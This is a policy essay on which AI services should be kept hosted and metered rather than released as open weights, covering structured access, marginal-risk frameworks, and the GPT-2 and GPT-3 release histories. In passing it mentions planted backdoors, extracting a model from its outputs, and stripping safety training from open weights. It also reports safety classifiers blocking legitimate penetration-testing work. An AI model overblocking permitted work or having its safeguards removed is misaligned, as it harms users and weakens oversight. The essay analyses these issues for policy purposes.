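# Which AI services should be offered only on a per-use basis, and why

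## What per-use access to an AI service means

Per-use access to an AI service means that the provider keeps a trained model on its own machines and customers send it requests over the internet. Customers receive the model's answers but never a copy of the model. Access is per-use whether customers pay by the request, pay by the month or pay nothing, because every use passes through the provider, who can refuse it or keep a record of it. The main alternative is for the developer to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model with no further contact with the developer.

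*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), by 26 authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, surveys how criminals and governments might abuse AI. Its appendix of open research questions includes this one, under the heading "Central Access Licensing Models": "What sorts of services might one want only available on a per-use basis?" The paper leaves the question unanswered, but in about a page it covers many of the considerations that people still argue over.

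"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes central access licensing, in which users reach a capability in secure data centres, under terms and conditions, while the developer keeps the underlying code. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges whether a text is favourable or hostile) this way when the paper was published. According to the paper, the arrangement should give a provider some leverage over misuse. The provider could limit the speed of use, which might stop harmful applications that depend on volume. It could also forbid malicious use in its terms, which would give it clear grounds for legal action after a breach. Charging for each use could make large attacks more expensive: automated spear phishing, where software writes a separate fraudulent email for each victim, is less profitable if every message carries a charge.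 Everybody could still use the capability, but bad actors would not get the technology behind it.

Brundage and colleagues also had doubts about central access. A customer may be able to reconstruct a model from its answers, which they called black box model extraction. Central access also hides the technology from well-intentioned researchers as well as bad actors. The provider or its employees may misuse a service on which many people depend, and users may never notice a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the model. Some participants in the Oxford workshop behind the report thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues left that concern out of their case for central access because they had limited themselves to direct malicious use. They also asked whether people without access could develop the technology themselves. If they can, keeping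 a model on the provider's machines does little more than delay them.

### The weights and the use of them

The case for per-use access rests on the fact that software is both information and a tool. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a file of model weights as information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and also as a tool that, on the right computer, can write an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. Publishing the file gives people both, while a hosted service lets them use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

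However, people who have a model's weights may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether a developer makes a component available) from access (whether a given person has the machines and skills to use it). It estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised Nvidia chips at a cost of about $200,000, before servers, and about $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision. Sending requests to a hosted copy of the same model cost $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, which makes the hosted copy the accessible option for a student or a small charity.

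So hardware requirements also limit who can run open-weight models. They are a poor safety measure because they exclude people by budget regardless of purpose, and they restrict some models and users less than others. Solaiman and colleagues note that small distilled versions (trained on other models' answers) of a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek could already run on a personal computer. Users can also avoid the upfront cost of hardware by renting cloud machines.

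### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems, has found a flaw and wants code that exploits it. She asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, to write the code.

Her software first presents credentials that tie the request to an account. The service then checks payment or identity. Anthropic sells Fable to any subscriber with a working payment method. Customers can also connect their own software through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), but Anthropic stops serving them when their prepaid credit runs out, until they buy more. Payment alone does not give access to Claude Mythos, a less restricted version of the same model. Individuals who apply under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* need a government photo ID and may have to take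 a live selfie.

The service then compares the tester's recent use with her quota. Most paid Claude plans have a session limit that resets every five hours and a weekly limit, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. If she is within both, a safeguard classifier, a second model that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones, scores her request. It would probably fail, because Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic then serves an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable. A provider can also place a classifier after the model to filter its output, a design that Shevlane describes for text generators.

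Providers normally keep a record of each use, whichever model answers. Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days for safety review, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*, although it is testing letting business customers store the data on their own infrastructure. Reviewers need these records because some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, four hundred questions about the same hospital's firewall warrant review, even though a single question would not. If reviewers find a pattern of misuse, the provider can close the account. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access under the vetted programme at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

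If the tester instead downloads an open-weight model of similar strength and runs it on her own machines, her requests never reach the developer. The developer therefore cannot require a login, check her identity, charge her for use, set a quota, log her requests or ban her. The classifiers are separate programs, so even if the developer publishes them with the weights, she can decline to run them. Any caution trained into the model remains, but Shevlane points out that a user who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove it. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see what she does. If she rents the open model from a hosting company, some of these controls return, though a customer whom that company turns away can still run the same weights elsewhere.

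An honest tester has reasons to prefer a downloaded model. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance and leaks of sensitive data among the drawbacks of an API. A provider can also change the model behind an API without notice, whereas a local copy stays the same. Classifiers also block legitimate work. Help Net Security reported that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and the company claims that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, about half of what the earlier version blocked did not need blocking.

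### Structured access

Shevlane used the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use an AI system under two kinds of restrictions. One kind stops them from using the system harmfully, and the other stops them from getting around the restrictions.

Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, as when a developer trains a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could ask customers what they plan to do and turn away those who plan to diagnose. Screening customers keeps the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It treated some uses as generally safe (such as extracting keywords from a passage),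 banned others (such as spam), and judged others case by case (such as writing social media posts).

Companies that built products on GPT-3 could further restrict what it would do. Shevlane gives the example of a mathematics chatbot. The company's software adds each user's question to the end of a fixed text containing a few sample exchanges. In one, the chatbot declines to name a presidential candidate because it answers only questions about mathematics. GPT-3 tends to follow the pattern of these examples. OpenAI could see the fixed text when it came through the API, so it could in theory notice if the company later removed the text and let the chatbot answer questions on any subject.

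Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the controls on use. Without them, a user can retrain the model to acquire a skill the developer left out, or repeat the original training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Hosting the model prevents modification because users have no copy to alter, but reproducing the model from its answers remains possible, and quotas only slow this down. Some software has to run on the user's own hardware, as in a self-driving car that cannot count on a connection. For these cases, Shevlane reviews several technical defences. One adds weights that have no effect on the model's performance unless someone changes them, in which case the model stops working well. Another makes the model work properly only with a secret key. He calls this kind of protection an uphill struggle and concludes that hosting is the better way to provide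 structured access.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot solve the problem by publishing part of a model and holding back the dangerous part, because the same knowledge of how to do something serves many ends. Users who get too little of it cannot use the technology at all, while those who get enough for the good uses also have enough for the bad ones. He finds no "sweet spot" in between. Partial disclosure does work well for facts. For example, a sniffer dog can show a customs officer whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else about the contents.

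His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft built in 2019. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. The chatbot could not reply without it, but users who looked online found substitute code that made it work. Shevlane grants that people willing to take that trouble may be more responsible on average, but this is a very crude way to filter users by purpose. He also faults disclosure because the developer cannot take the information back and recipients can pass it on.

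The argument is convincing for general-purpose models, where the same ability to write fluent text or sound code underlies nearly every use. It is weaker where the dangerous skill depends on separate knowledge that the developer can leave out of training, so that a published model lacks the skill from the start. Shevlane would reply that users can add the skill through further training. That is true in principle, but how hard it is depends on the skill and the data it requires. Whether a sweet spot exists is therefore partly an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each service.

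Whether or not this argument holds, hosting lets a developer restrict or withdraw a model once harm appears. This matters a good deal if nobody can forecast misuse well before release. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the chapter, invokes the Collingridge dilemma on this point, the idea that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are apparent.

The objection that troubled the Oxford workshop also applies to structured access, because the companies that sell the service make the decisions. Shevlane replies that open release lets each person use the technology freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also does not expect the weak to gain most from free availability, since an employee cannot simply start using a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. This is a fair answer to the claim that open weights by themselves democratise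 AI, but it does not show that companies will decide well. Shevlane does not claim that they will, and he wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for who gets access to what.

### From open weights to no release

The most open option is to let anyone download the weights, as with Llama 3.1 405B. A developer can also give local copies to a chosen group, or lock them with licence keys that expire, but it cannot monitor what happens on the recipients' machines. Hosted services with open sign-up are more restrictive. Anyone with an account, and usually a means of payment, may send requests, subject to classifiers and terms of use. Under vetted access, the provider still hosts the model but admits only people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The most closed option is to release nothing, which also has drawbacks, since outside researchers cannot study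 the model for dangers and nobody benefits from it.

In a separate entry of the same appendix, Brundage and colleagues suggested something close to vetted access. They proposed sharing especially hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, only among organisations that had established security routines or agreed to random inspection.

Some arrangements fall between these levels because they restrict how people can use a model. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about proteins of the COVID-19 virus but no way to query the model, which Shevlane considers related to cloud access. Anthropic now lets its Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining a vetting programme if they use it through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them.

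A developer can also offer a hosted model at several levels of access at once. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations apply for access to Mythos. Open weights do not allow this, because everyone downloads the same file. A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but publication cannot be undone.

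### Hosting, metering and vetting

Per-use access to an AI service involves three separate decisions: where the model runs (hosting), whether the provider counts each use so that it can charge for it or limit it (metering), and whether the provider checks who the user is (vetting). The terms "per-use" and "pay-per-use" conflate these decisions and suggest that payment provides the protection.

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how easily people can confuse per-use billing with a safety restriction. On Pro, one of Anthropic's subscriptions for individuals, the model is available only with usage credits, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Usage credits are prepaid money from which Anthropic deducts the cost of each request at its standard API rates. Pro subscribers also need Anthropic's approval to use the model.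 A comparison with Fable 5.1, which Notebookcheck calls the "same model with different safeguards", suggests that the per-use billing is not a safety measure, even though it may look like one from outside.

| Service | Who runs the model | Metering | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, downloaded | The user | None by the developer | Anyone with the hardware |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Pro | Anthropic | Usage credits from the first request | Any subscriber |
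| Claude Fable 5.1 on Max | Anthropic | Up to half the weekly limit, then credits | Any subscriber |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 on Pro | Anthropic | Usage credits from the first request | Approved users |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 on Max | Anthropic | An allowance shared with Fable, then credits | Approved users |

A user's subscription determines whether they pay per use, and the model determines whether they need approval. A Pro subscriber needs credits for Fable too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, but doesn't need approval. An approved user on Max, a more expensive plan, gets Mythos as part of the subscription. The same rules apply to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic charges the same price for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If per-use billing were meant to restrain dangerous use, one would expect it to treat the restricted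 model differently.

The reported reasons for charging per use for Fable are commercial. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these products closely, wrote in July that Anthropic's original reason for removing it from subscribers' allowances was a shortage of computing capacity. The company also acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

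Usage credits loosen a limit, because a Max subscriber who has used up the weekly allowance can pay to continue. The monthly spending cap protects the customer's money, and users set it themselves, with "unlimited" among the options. A cap that users could not pay to lift would be closer to the limits on speed of use that Brundage and colleagues wrote about. Counting requests also helps a provider notice someone who is copying a model. Whether the price alone can deter an attacker depends on how much the attack earns.

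Hosting comes first among the three because vetting and metering are easy to get around without it. A developer can vet the people to whom it sends a file of weights, but any of them can pass the file on, and users can tamper with a meter that runs on their own computers. The 2018 question is therefore mainly about which services' weights the developer should keep. A developer that keeps the weights must then decide whether to serve anyone who pays or only people it has checked. It can choose a billing method on commercial grounds.

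## Criteria for deciding which services need it

A developer deciding whether to keep a service's weights on its own machines can work through six questions:

1. How much does the service add to what a harmful user could already do?
2. How bad is one successful misuse, and can anyone reverse it?
3. Does the harm need many uses?
4. Can the provider tell harmful use from legitimate use?
5. How long will the restriction hold?
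6. What do legitimate users lose?

All six criteria draw on published work, but their arrangement is original to this report. If a service gives no additional help to people who would misuse it, there is little need to assess it further, because restricting it would burden legitimate users without protecting anyone.

### What the service adds

Marginal risk is the harm a service adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) called it the critical question for proposals to restrict open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a procedure for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then presents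 evidence of additional risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered them all.

They also applied the procedure to two threats in early 2024. They rated the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and the team knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They rated it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because a model tuned to produce one person's likeness is much easier for a novice to use than Photoshop. The software rating predates models like Claude Mythos, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a description of current risk.

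The result depends on what the analyst compares the service with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including older tools and hosted models, but warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since users get around their safeguards too. For a developer deciding whether to host, I think the natural baseline is whatever a refused customer would use instead, such as a rival's open model, a search engine or a hired expert.

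Assessing each release by its marginal risk can miss how risk accumulates, though. Suppose ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Each release adds little risk, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US Commerce Department agency, accepts marginal risk as the right measure but cautions that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

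### Damage, volume and intent

The question about severity comes from *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, in which Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a model specialised for biological design or critical infrastructure needs tighter access restrictions than an equally capable general model, because it could do more harm in the worst case. They do not consider whether anyone can reverse the damage, which matters because a provider learns about misuse partly by seeing it happen. After a fraud, a bank can refund the customer while the provider closes the fraudster's account and tightens the service, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released.

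Metering helps only when the harm takes many uses. Brundage and colleagues suggested limiting speed and charging for each use, and both work against such harms. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists rate limits as a defence against automated data scraping. But someone who needs a single answer will get it within any quota that lets honest customers work. A tight quota on a model that finds flaws could even hinder defenders more than attackers, because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.

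If metering cannot stop the harm, the provider has to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. It can usually recognise a request for faked sexual images of a real person from the request itself. Requests to search a program for flaws are harder to judge, because the program's owner and an attacker may send the same one. Kapoor and colleagues call separating these uses a "nontrivial classification problem", and they doubt that monitoring a hosted model would reliably catch this kind of misuse. Vetting customers can help, since it gives the provider more information about who is asking. It helps less when the harmful user works for an approved organisation or has stolen an employee's login.

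### Duration and cost to users

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater for models with downloadable weights than for the same kind of model without them. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines. Finally, future releases must add to the risk from models whose weights are already public, because a restriction cannot recall those weights.

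The last condition puts a time limit on most restrictions. NTIA expected open models to match the leading closed ones "within months or years", and it recommended that the government measure the delay. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated it at 5 to 22 months in 2024. NTIA also wanted audits of the more advanced closed models, to learn what open models would soon be able to do. How much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it. Six months is long enough to fix many known software flaws, but it does little for someone whose face appears in photographs all over the internet.

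Withholding a model's weights can prevent legitimate uses. Kapoor and colleagues note that local copies matter in healthcare and finance, where rules or confidentiality may stop an organisation from sending data to an outside company. Scientists need models that stay available, because they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its provider has retired. Some also need models without safety filters. One team wanted to simulate online behaviour, including abuse, which most closed models would have suppressed. Open weights also help cyber defenders. NTIA cites several tools built by adapting open models, including Security-BERT, which detects cyber threats while protecting private data.

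A provider can reduce some of these losses without publishing the weights. Brammer describes a research API that shows users more of how a model works, while the provider can still cut off their access. But this does not help a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside provider.

### How published frameworks choose an access level

Brammer's report includes a matrix that rates seven levels of access on six kinds of risk. It rates the risk of malicious use as low if the developer releases nothing or only a technical paper, low-medium for an ordinary API, medium for a research API, medium-high for downloadable models and high for fully open models. The ratings are based partly on a working group's collective judgement and are the same for every model. The matrix deliberately leaves out benefits. A developer can therefore use it to see that offering a model for download is riskier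 than hosting it, but not to decide whether the difference matters for a particular service.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. For models above a safety threshold that are still valuable to science, it suggests either downloads for verified researchers, as some biomedical databases offer, or sandboxes in which researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights. I find the sandbox more convincing. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the weights leaked within about a week of the first applications, according to Brammer.

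Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to everyone, those for research and development would require more identification as they become more capable, and frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, its domain of use, and a combined measure of purpose and safety record. It goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a modest model can face the strictest rules because of what it is for. Regulators or independent evaluators would administer the tiers.

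Suppose a developer has tuned a large language model to find flaws in water utilities' control software and wants to offer it to utilities for daily use. The frameworks lead to different conclusions about whether it should be offered only on a per-use basis, and under some of them the conclusion depends on whether an equally good model is already free to download.

| Framework | If an equal model is already downloadable | If no equal model exists |
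|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Little marginal risk from publishing | Depends on evidence for this threat |
| NTIA | No marginal risk that would justify restriction | Monitor, and restrict if evidence of higher risk appears |
| Brammer | Low-medium risk if hosted, medium-high or high otherwise | The same |
| Özcan and colleagues | Publish only if a risk assessment supports it | The same, with sandboxes or verified access as alternatives |
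| Toh and Jain | Vetted organisations only | Vetted organisations only |

Toh and Jain would restrict the model even if anyone could download an equivalent one, because none of their criteria covers what is already available. I think this is a mistake in a rule for single services, since an attacker who was refused access would download the other model. But their rule avoids the problem of the ten developers, because each new release has to meet the same standard regardless of what others have published.

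If no equal model exists, the main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to early 2024 could not establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, and HAI cited the same lack of evidence in questioning proposed restrictions. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they deny that this is evidence of safety and argue that the developer should show that release is safe. NTIA took neither position in July 2024, when it judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended collecting more.

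NTIA's report also excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because the executive order that commissioned it defined the models to be covered by size. The agency admitted that size is a poor guide to performance, and it made an exception for biological design tools. A similar cut-off in an access rule would miss small specialised models, which are also the easiest to run at home.

The frameworks offer less help in weighing the harm a restriction prevents against what it costs. NTIA assesses the risks and benefits of several policies, including restriction, but considers the marginal risks and benefits of open models extremely difficult to quantify. Kapoor and colleagues say plainly that their procedure has no way of trading benefits against risks. Toh and Jain weigh the two in general terms before writing their rule as a formula:

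B = the largest X for which R(C, A, D, K) ≤ Rmax

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download), and B is the broadest access allowed. R is the expected harm. It depends on capability (C), autonomy (A), domain (D) and the strength of the provider's control (K), which weakens as access broadens. Rmax is the most risk a regulator will tolerate. The formula has no term for the service's value to its users, so two equally risky models would get the same access even if one were far more useful.

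### The monthly value of a restriction

A simple expected-value calculation puts both sides in the same units:

net value per month = attempts × added chance of success × damage × share stopped − losses to users − running costs

Attempts is the number of harmful attempts people make each month. The added chance is how much the service raises the probability that an attempt succeeds, compared with the next best tool. Damage is the average harm caused by one success. The share stopped is the proportion of this additional harm that the restriction prevents, which depends on whether quotas work and whether the provider can recognise harmful users.

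Suppose criminals use a service in 40 attempts a month, and it raises each attempt's chance of success by five percentage points. The service then causes two additional successes a month. If each does $20 million of damage, a restriction that prevents 60% of the $40 million total saves $24 million. If losses to users and running costs total $10 million a month, the restriction's net benefit is $14 million a month, or $84 million over six months.

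If someone publishes an equally good open model, the added chance falls to zero, because a refused criminal can do just as well with that model. The restriction then saves nothing but still costs $10 million a month. If the provider leaves it in place, these costs will cancel out the $84 million in less than nine months. Providers therefore have good reason to set a review date when they introduce a restriction, and to watch what rival developers publish in the meantime.

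Two of these estimates matter most. With everything else unchanged, the restriction breaks even if the added chance is about 0.02 instead of 0.05, or if the restriction stops 25% of the harm instead of 60%. A provider could easily be wrong by that much about either.

If a restriction keeps a security team from finding flaws in its own software, the people who rely on that software suffer too. Their losses are easy to overlook, but the decision to restrict a service should account for them. The provider's finances are a poor guide to that decision, because the provider loses sales when it restricts a service, while misuse mostly harms strangers. A company left to decide for itself may therefore restrict too little. It may also restrict too much if it fears for its reputation, because it doesn't bear all the losses that result from turning away a useful customer.

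### Rare and catastrophic harm

The calculation works best for frequent crimes such as fraud, where investigators can count the attempts and the losses, and works badly for harms that have never happened. Suppose one group a month tries to cause a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, and a restriction would stop 60% of the additional harm from a service. If the service raises each attempt's chance of success by one in a million, the restriction saves $600,000 a month. If it raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the restriction saves $60 million a month. A restriction that costs $10 million a month is therefore worthwhile only if the higher estimate is right. We can't learn from experience which estimate is right, because even at one in ten thousand the service would cause only one additional disaster in about 800 years.

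Testing the model itself only partly helps in deciding whether to restrict it. NTIA points out that knowing how to design a biological or chemical weapon may be easier than making one, which takes laboratory equipment and skill. A model could therefore double a novice's score on a written test and barely change the chance of an attack. The chance could rise much more if the novice already had the equipment and lacked only the knowledge. NTIA adds that most research studies models already released, so evidence for withholding weights may arrive too late. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure also misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

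A developer facing this much uncertainty could use a fixed limit like Toh and Jain's Rmax, but it would still have to estimate the risk to know whether a model was under it. Publication is irreversible, which is a stronger argument for caution. If a year of testing is likely to narrow the estimates, waiting a year has a value that the monthly calculation leaves out. This doesn't justify waiting forever, especially if no test under way could change the decision.

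### Openness as the default

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues against restricting people to hosted services. Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was responding to proposals to license the development of advanced models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse would be to keep everyone away from the full model and let them use it through a narrow service.

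He expects this to fail if AI becomes very powerful, because the full model would then be far more useful than the restricted service, and everyone who wanted power or money would try to get it. Some would steal the weights or bribe an employee. Others would train their own model, which he estimated would cost around $100 million, an amount most governments and large companies could afford. Careful people would use the restricted service while ruthless and rich people had the full model. He worries about that concentration of power more than about misuse. If AI turns out to be less powerful than people fear, he thinks ordinary liability for misuse is enough.

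Howard would rather regulate what people do with models and protect sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA. He also thinks defenders benefit most from openness, because most people are not malicious and many more experts could look for threats if they had full access.

Later work supports parts of this case more cautiously. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers of closed models alone decide what those models may say, while open weights let others decide differently. They also warn that many products built on one model may all fail in the same way. HAI suggests that some controls work better downstream of the model. For faked sexual images, that could mean acting against the websites that distribute specially tuned models, since the underlying image generators already run on ordinary laptops.

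Toh and Jain accept most of the benefits of open weights and would keep them for less capable systems, so the dispute is mainly about the most capable ones. They argue that developers of those systems must remain able to respond to misuse. Testing before release is a weak substitute, because people may end up using a modified version of the tested model. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain concede that their tiers would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some weights will leak or be released by developers who ignore the rules.

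I think the reply succeeds for harms that are severe and hard to reverse. Liability deters people who have something to lose and can be found by the courts, and it compensates victims only when money can repair the damage. Howard's point about defenders also depends on the harm. Open access helps most where defenders can act on what they learn as quickly as attackers can, as when a programmer fixes a flaw the same day. It helps much less if the defence is a vaccine that takes months to make. With vetted access, a provider can give known defenders the best tools first, although it will miss capable people who work alone or for organisations it doesn't know.

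Howard's argument is also stronger against licensing laws than against one company's decision to host one model, because that company does not stop anyone else from training or publishing another. His objection becomes much harder to answer if every leading developer makes the same choice or a law requires it, because people outside those companies would then have no comparable model to inspect or adapt.

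## Text generators and the price of a phishing message

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, after delaying for nine months out of caution. The following year, it kept GPT-3's weights on its own machines and offered the model on a per-use basis. OpenAI explained its reasons each time, and phishing was one of its concerns from the start, so the two models are a useful first test of the criteria.

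### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could write a page or more of coherent prose, but only about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. It did worse on technical topics and sometimes described fires burning under water.

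OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, and published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company was worried about: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

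Larger versions followed in May and August, while selected partners studied the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits. EFF, a US digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before publishing the research, and blamed this for headlines about a "robot apocalypse". Shevlane does not count the staged release as structured access. The smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

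Within months, other groups had replicated GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None had yet published a full-size model, and some had adopted staged release themselves. Then Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Gokaslan and Cohen, both students at Brown University, had to rebuild the training data because OpenAI had not shared it. Their dataset still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Some found replication harder, and *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt from mid-2019, describes problems with Google's AI chips that its author could solve only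 by trial and error.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the full model's text was only slightly more credible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies.

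The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. That lack is better evidence that withholding the full version was no longer useful, since a nearly equal model was already public and other groups could build the full one.

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing, which would have given email providers a defence whoever had the model. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI judged this too low for a filter working alone, having estimated in August that one might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of honest emails blocks 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew.

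### GPT-3 behind an API

When it launched its API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights. Selling access would pay for its research. The models were expensive to run, so smaller businesses would benefit more from a hosted service than from a file they could not use. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, but it could not control an open model that proved harmful.

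The commercial and safety reasons favoured the same decision, so the decision does not show how much weight OpenAI gave to each. On safety, OpenAI argued that it could not predict how people would use GPT-3 and wanted to be able to change its mind. This argument did not depend on a forecast that the model would do harm.

At first OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how open-ended it was. The company banned spam outright. Open-endedness helps explain why it generally allowed keyword extraction but judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. A keyword tool cannot write a fraudulent email, but a program that writes posts might be used by a shop announcing a sale or by someone running hundreds of fake accounts. OpenAI considered a tool especially easy to misuse if it let anyone generate large amounts of text from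 any prompt. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the length of the output, restricting the topic or having a person check the text.

OpenAI relaxed these controls over about two years. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records most of the steps:

- In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts.
- In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for GPT-3. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including a free content filter for developers.
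- In January 2022 it simplified the rules for tools that write advertising copy and articles.
- In October 2022 it let developers launch an application without waiting for approval.
- In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications at all.

OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and used automated and manual monitoring instead. It expected this to be "more effective at preventing misuse", according to an announcement that a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. That is plausible for phishing, because a fraudster can describe a harmless product on a registration form but still has to request the fraudulent emails, and monitoring could detect those requests.

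OpenAI's policies effective from 20 November 2026 still prohibit fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. They also require companies to get approval before reselling direct access to OpenAI's models. This matters for enforcement because a reseller can serve thousands of people unknown to OpenAI through one account, and OpenAI then cannot ban one of them without the reseller's help.

Hosting its models has helped OpenAI stop some attackers. OpenAI (2024) said that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI is right that hosting gave it this control, but the hackers could look for another model, and how much they lost depends on how much worse that model was.

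### Charging for email

A per-use charge or a rate limit could restrain mass spear phishing even if the provider cannot recognise fraudulent requests. Brundage and colleagues compared the charge to earlier proposals for a "tax" on email.

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a spammer can profit even if nearly everyone ignores the message. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor first proposed making the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email. A few seconds of computing would not trouble someone writing to a friend, but would add up for someone sending millions of messages.

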